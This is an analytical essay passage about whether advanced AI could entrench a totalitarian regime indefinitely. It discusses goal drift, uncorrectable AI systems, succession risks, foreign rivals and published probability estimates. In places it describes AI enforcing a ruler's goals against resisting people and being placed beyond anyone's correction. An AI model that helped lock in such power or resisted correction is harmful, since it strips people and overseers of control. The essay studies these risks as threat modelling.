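| Machines can apply the goals to situations he never imagined | At least as good as his best ministers in most fields |
| Machines can detect drift in their own goals and in those of their replacements | Better at auditing AI than anyone has yet shown to be possible |
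| Machines can enforce the goals against people who resist | Close to human level at office and physical work, because any people they still needed could refuse |
| No outside power can stop them | Far ahead of all rivals, unless the rivals agree to the arrangement |

Today only the first premise clearly holds. Less capable AI could still lower a regime's yearly risk of falling by helping it find conspirators or pay for a larger guard. But people would have to run the regime after the ruler's death, and they could change its goals.

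The second premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a perfectly stored instruction can still be ambiguous. Suppose a ruler orders his machines to keep his family in power. A century later, two branches of the family both claim the throne, and one of them wants to hold elections. The ruler never said which branch he would prefer, or whether an elected descendant would count as keeping the family in power.

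If the premises about judgement and drift hold for AI, it might remove Caplan's dilemma. A ruler could have AI study foreign technology and report back, without sending his heirs abroad. The AI could read about life in richer, freer countries and still keep its original goals, provided its training had fixed them firmly enough.

### Heirs, engineers and updates

Rulers have long tried to avoid the problem of succession by extending their own lives. Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, received blood transfusions from young people, according to 80,000 Hours. President Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on longevity research, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

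Nazarbayev then resigned in 2019 in favour of a hand-picked successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, but remained head of the Security Council. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan after him. When unrest broke out in January 2022, Tokayev took over as head of the council, and later that year the capital became Astana again. An AI successor with no ambitions of its own might have been more likely to leave Nazarbayev's position intact.

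Handovers can bring down even a fairly secure dynasty. If one takes place every 25 years and each has a 10 percent chance of ending the regime, the regime has only a 35 percent chance of surviving the ten handovers in 250 years. AI could reduce disputes among heirs by enforcing the dead ruler's choice of successor. But an heir who lost out would have a strong motive to bribe the system's engineers to change that choice.

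A ruler could make an AI system impossible to change so that his heirs can't replace his goals with theirs, but then nobody could correct a mistake in it. If he allows changes, his heirs can make them too. He also has to decide when to give up control. He has in effect abdicated once he can no longer take power back from the system, but until then anyone who steals his password can take it as well.

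Technical failure is another danger. Suppose the state keeps ten copies of the system, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and replaces any that fail. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 100 billion billion. But if a war or a shared software fault has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of destroying all ten together, the system will last only about 1,000 years on average, however many copies there are.

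The ruler could not learn much about such rare failures by watching the system work. If it ran for 30 years without abandoning his goals, he could be 95 percent confident only that its chance of abandoning them in any given year was below about 10 percent. Simulations would help only if they resembled the world of the next century.

The system would also need updates to keep up with foreign AI, and each new version would be another succession. If the state installed two versions a year and each had a one in 1,000 chance of permanently losing the original goals, there would be an 18 percent chance of losing them within a century and an 86 percent chance within a millennium. A state with no rivals could avoid this risk by no longer updating the system.

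### Why security at home is not enough

Foreign powers caused only 4 percent of the regime endings that Geddes and colleagues counted. If a regime has a 5 percent chance of falling each year, and foreign powers account for the same share of that risk, they contribute 0.2 percentage points. AI that removed every other danger would raise the regime's average lifespan from 20 years to 500, but its chance of lasting 2,000 years would still be only about 2 percent.

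The foreign risk might also grow if the regime's economy fell behind. Suppose the regime and a rival start equally rich, but the regime grows by 1 percent a year because it forbids disruptive changes, while its rival grows by 3 percent. After a century the rival is about seven times as rich, and after two centuries about 50 times. The rival can then afford far better weapons, and the regime's people and officials can see how much richer they could be.

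Nuclear weapons might protect a weaker regime from invasion, as Fearon argues they protect North Korea. Caplan wrote for Econlib (2009) that Soviet communism could have lasted forever with strict internal security and nuclear weapons. However, the weapons would have to keep deterring a regime's rivals despite every new technology those rivals invented. To be safe forever, the regime would have to keep up with its rivals or stop them from advancing.

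A regime's power abroad affects its chance of becoming permanent. If AI gave it a decisive military advantage, it could disarm other countries, monitor their research and attack any project that might threaten it. Weaker forms of influence would help much less. Selling surveillance cameras to friendly dictators might keep those dictators in power, but a single prosperous democracy could still give the regime's officials reason to doubt their own system.

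A regime might also reach this position without conquest. Finnveden and co-authors think an AI institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. Caplan's greatest political fear is a world government, because a totalitarian one would have no foreign enemies and no freer country for its people to envy. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this danger but thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk, since countries may need to cooperate to prevent other catastrophes.

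For the same reason, measures that keep several countries strong make a permanent regime less likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties.

David Althaus doubts that other countries would all oppose a stable totalitarian power (*David Althaus's Shortform*). Germany, Italy and Japan were allies in the Second World War, and he sees a loose alliance today between Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. He guesses that autocracies produce 20 to 25 percent of the world's economic output. If defence turned out to be easier than attack, autocracies might keep a similar share of the future without ever dominating the rest of the world.

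### Whether complex systems can stay the same

Some people doubt that any complex society or machine can keep the same goals for so long. Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he listed this claim among the weakest parts of his case. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it relied on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* later gave a fuller argument.

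Karnofsky also mentions criticism from the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson argues that large software systems become more fragile as programmers keep adapting them to new uses, and that simulated human minds would probably have the same problem. An AI that governed for centuries would have to adapt constantly, so it might become fragile too.

Finnveden and his co-authors would answer that the institution can always restore an earlier copy. That copy would not know what had happened since it was made, so another system would have to brief it. If that system had already drifted, it might pass on its own view of events, and the restored copy might come to share that view.

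Over a thousand years, a population might adopt new religions, stop speaking the ruler's language or have too few children to replace themselves. A regime that tried to prevent all such changes would face an enormous task and probably a stagnant economy. It could instead allow any change that did not threaten its main goals. The Chinese Communist Party has done something like this since 1949, abandoning collective farming and allowing private fortunes while keeping its monopoly on power. Social change is therefore a much greater obstacle for a ruler who wants to preserve a whole way of life than for one who only wants his chosen successors to stay in charge.

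Even the philosopher Toby Ord, who warns about lasting dystopias, thinks they must all end eventually. But in a passage quoted by 80,000 Hours, he argues that a dystopia could still be an existential catastrophe if it left humanity much more likely to die out afterwards than to recover.

### Estimates of the probability

80,000 Hours estimates the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses:

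- 25 percent that technology, particularly AI, makes it possible to entrench a regime in this way
- 25 percent that a leader or group then tries
- 5 percent that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed

The product is about 0.3 percent. The organisation stresses that it is very uncertain about all three numbers. Raising them to 50, 50 and 20 percent would give a product of 5 percent. The organisation's *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) puts the chance at "much less than 1%".

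80,000 Hours's newer estimate is about 100 times higher than the one in an earlier version of its article, which multiplied 10, 3 and 1 percent to get about one in 30,000. The two estimates used somewhat different steps, but a change of that size shows how little evidence supports either figure.

The calculation also leaves out one of the article's scenarios, in which a totalitarian government entrenches itself in one large country without dominating the world. The final 5 percent covers only cases in which a government gains a decisive advantage over rivals, so the calculation probably understates the chance of very long-lasting rule in a single country.

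Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over ten centuries, that is about 0.5 percent per century, close to 80,000 Hours' figure. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 percent if only one is left. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall estimate would imply about a one in five chance of a world government. A reader who thinks that chance is much too high would have reason to lower the 5 percent estimate accordingly.

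| Source | What the estimate covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, newer version | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage and entrenches its rule, over about a century | 0.3 percent |
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 | 5 percent |
| Althaus | A totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a significant part of the future and causes vast suffering indefinitely | Perhaps more than 1 percent |

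Althaus gives no calculation and says that he has not thought much about the number. None of these estimates is based on similar past cases, because there are none. 80,000 Hours chose a low figure for success partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, so the true risk would be higher if governments took that figure as a reason not to resist.
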